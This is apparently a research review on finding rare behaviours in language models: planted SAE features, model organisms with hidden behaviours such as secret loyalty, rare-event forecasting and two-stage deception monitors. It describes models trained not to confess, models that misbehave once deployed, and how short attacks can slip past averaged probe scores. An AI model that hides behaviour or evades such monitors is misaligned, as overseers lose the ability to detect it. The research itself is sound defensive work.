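Researchers can measure what a method misses by planting the signal themselves. They train a model to show a known behaviour after a trigger, then vary the share of inputs that contain the trigger. For each share, they run the method with and without stabilization and plot how often it finds the component responsible for the behaviour.

A simple calculation shows what such a plot might reveal. In the earlier circuit example, component A had an effect of 1.0 on a few prompts and component B had an effect of 0.05 on every prompt. If A is the planted component and there is no measurement noise, each rule ranks it first only if the share of triggered prompts exceeds a certain level:

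| Ranking rule | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Median | 50% |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | 9.5% |
| Mean | 5% |
| Mean square | 0.25% |

If the scores are noisy, the mean square would also be high for components whose scores merely fluctuate. Researchers should therefore count how many irrelevant components each rule selects, as well as how often it finds the planted one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on artificial activations. They planted 3,200 features, some active in about one example in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the planted features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If TopK found exactly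 the most frequent 43%, it missed every feature active in fewer than about one example in 1,100.

When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so unequal frequency explains most of its loss. It can't explain the other types' failures as well, since one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 features under the same condition.

A better training method may recover more of the rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 planted features into fifths by frequency and plots recovery for each group. Its method, BeFOND, recovered more than the standard SAEs in every group, including the rarest, though the plot covers only one seed. Changes that revive inactive features also helped the standard SAEs find rare features.

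These tests can still be too easy. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the lowest base probability that a feature is active is one in 2,000, so good results there don't show that an SAE would find a feature active on one token in a million.

Researchers have also built "model organisms", which are language models with deliberately planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator succeeded more often with models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviour harder to find. A recovery rate therefore depends on how researchers planted the behaviour as well as on the detection method.

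Planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found clear signs of what they had been trained to do, even in their activations on unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many goals and would probably leave weaker, more scattered traces. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data.

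They can also be harder to find if the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 models with planted quirks, using a tool called the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words. The tool revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They advise against mixing in chat data without checking its effects, since some of the models trained this way had become worse at conversation. They suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones instead:

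W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

Lowering q makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour. It doesn't make the behaviour rarer, so researchers still need to vary how often the trigger appears.

### Intervene where the component is active

Once an analyst has a candidate component, the most direct test is to replace its value on the inputs where it is active and measure the change in output on each one. Suppose it has an effect of A on a fraction p of N inputs, and each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratios are

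- pA√N/σ when averaging over all inputs
- A√(pN)/σ when averaging over only the active ones

Restricting the test to active inputs improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/√p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the component is active. With an effect of 1.0 on 20 of 1,000 prompts and noise of 0.5 per prompt, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 8.9. For a component active on one input in 10,000, it rises a hundredfold.

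Inputs selected by a component's measured effect will include some where noise made the effect look large. The analyst should therefore select inputs by the component's activity, or check the effect with new measurements. Running the same intervention on other components with similar activity shows whether any disturbance of that size would change the output.

The result also depends on what replaces the component's value. Méloux and colleagues altered prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words, at levels from 0.01 to 5. The components that appeared important changed with the noise level, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. An analyst can try several realistic replacements and report the effect of each, because averaging the effects could hide one that appears with only a single replacement.

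### Calculate what zero cases rule out

If a behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the rate after n samples with no cases is about 4.6/n, so ruling out the same rate takes about 46,000 samples.

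This assumes that the detector would recognize every case. If it has recall r, the limit becomes 3/(rn), so a probe that catches 40% of lies would need about 75,000 samples to rule out a lying rate of one in 10,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish between simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find misbehaviour in them.

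The samples must also resemble the conversations the developer cares about. OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times greater. Much of the error came from imperfect simulation, and some from changes in what users asked. More samples of the same kind would not correct either problem. Sample size also limits which failures can be found, because a run of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

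### Estimate rarer events without waiting for them

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from queries that rarely produce them. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in rarity. The top 0.001% are then forecast to have a p of at least about 1.7%.

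They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts based on the ten highest scores missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that used the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

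Each forecast uses only ten scores, so it is sensitive to the choice of queries. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given p, averaging forecasts from many random query sets halved their method's error but barely reduced the baseline's. This is consistent with their method's error being mostly variance and the baseline's being mostly bias. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the evaluation size, and assumed that later queries would come from the same source.

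Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models of one to four layers. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

P(event) = E_q[1(event) × p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and 1(event) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the event occurs in 10% of samples from q, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times less likely under p. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million, and 1,000 samples from q would contain about 100 examples of the event.

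Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It assumes the parts are independent, which may be false. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find a triggering input, so Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation. They suggest such methods might eventually detect a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves once it sees signs of deployment, though their tests covered only single-token outputs.

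*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one in ten activations passes the first of six increasingly strict thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The extrapolation tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

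Others estimate how often a model's random choice of words leads to a rare answer. Angell and colleagues steered a model towards harmful answers, using a vector built from examples of such answers, and then corrected their estimate for the steering. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) needs no such examples, because it changes the model's weights to make the event more common. For certain token patterns with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training.

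A developer can estimate how often some rare behaviours occur without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but the probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, not to real use.

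All of these methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. Importance sampling can also produce estimates that are stable but wrong. If a behaviour arises in two equally likely ways and the altered model produces only one of them, repeated estimates may all be close to half the true probability.

### Follow a sensitive screen with a steadier check

Few developers can afford to run a slow, accurate check on every conversation. They can use a cheap screen to choose which conversations to check, but its cutoff determines what they lose. The table returns to the 10,000 conversations with one deceptive case. The analyst reads each conversation once, then takes 25 new readings of those that pass:

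| First-stage cutoff | Chance of keeping the deceptive case | Harmless conversations kept | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 228 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 84% | 1,586 | 39,700 |
| 0 | 98% | 5,000 | 125,000 |

The average of 25 readings will almost certainly identify the deceptive conversation if it reaches the second stage. Checking all 10,000 conversations this way would take 250,000 readings.

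Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a similar way, using two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Gemini classifies only the prompts in between.

Their weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. They report that a combination could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash only about 2% of prompts if every prompt cost the same to check. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving in cost is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Sending too many prompts to Flash raised the combined error, because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's on prompts where the probe was more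 accurate.

The second stage can't recover an attack that the probe has cleared, because it never sees the prompt. Whatever the second stage does,

recall ≤ 1 − P(score at or below the lower threshold | attack)

If the probe clears 40% of attacks of some kind, the system can catch at most 60% of them, even with a perfect second stage. Averaging scores over the whole text is therefore risky in a first stage, because it can push a short attack below the lower threshold. A noisier screen, such as a maximum over short windows, is safer, and the second stage can remove the false alarms.

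A developer can estimate how many attacks the first stage misses by also sending a random sample of the conversations it cleared to the second stage. If the second stage finds no attacks in 3,000 of them, the rate among cleared conversations is probably below one in 1,000, provided the second stage would have recognized the attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no attacks found.
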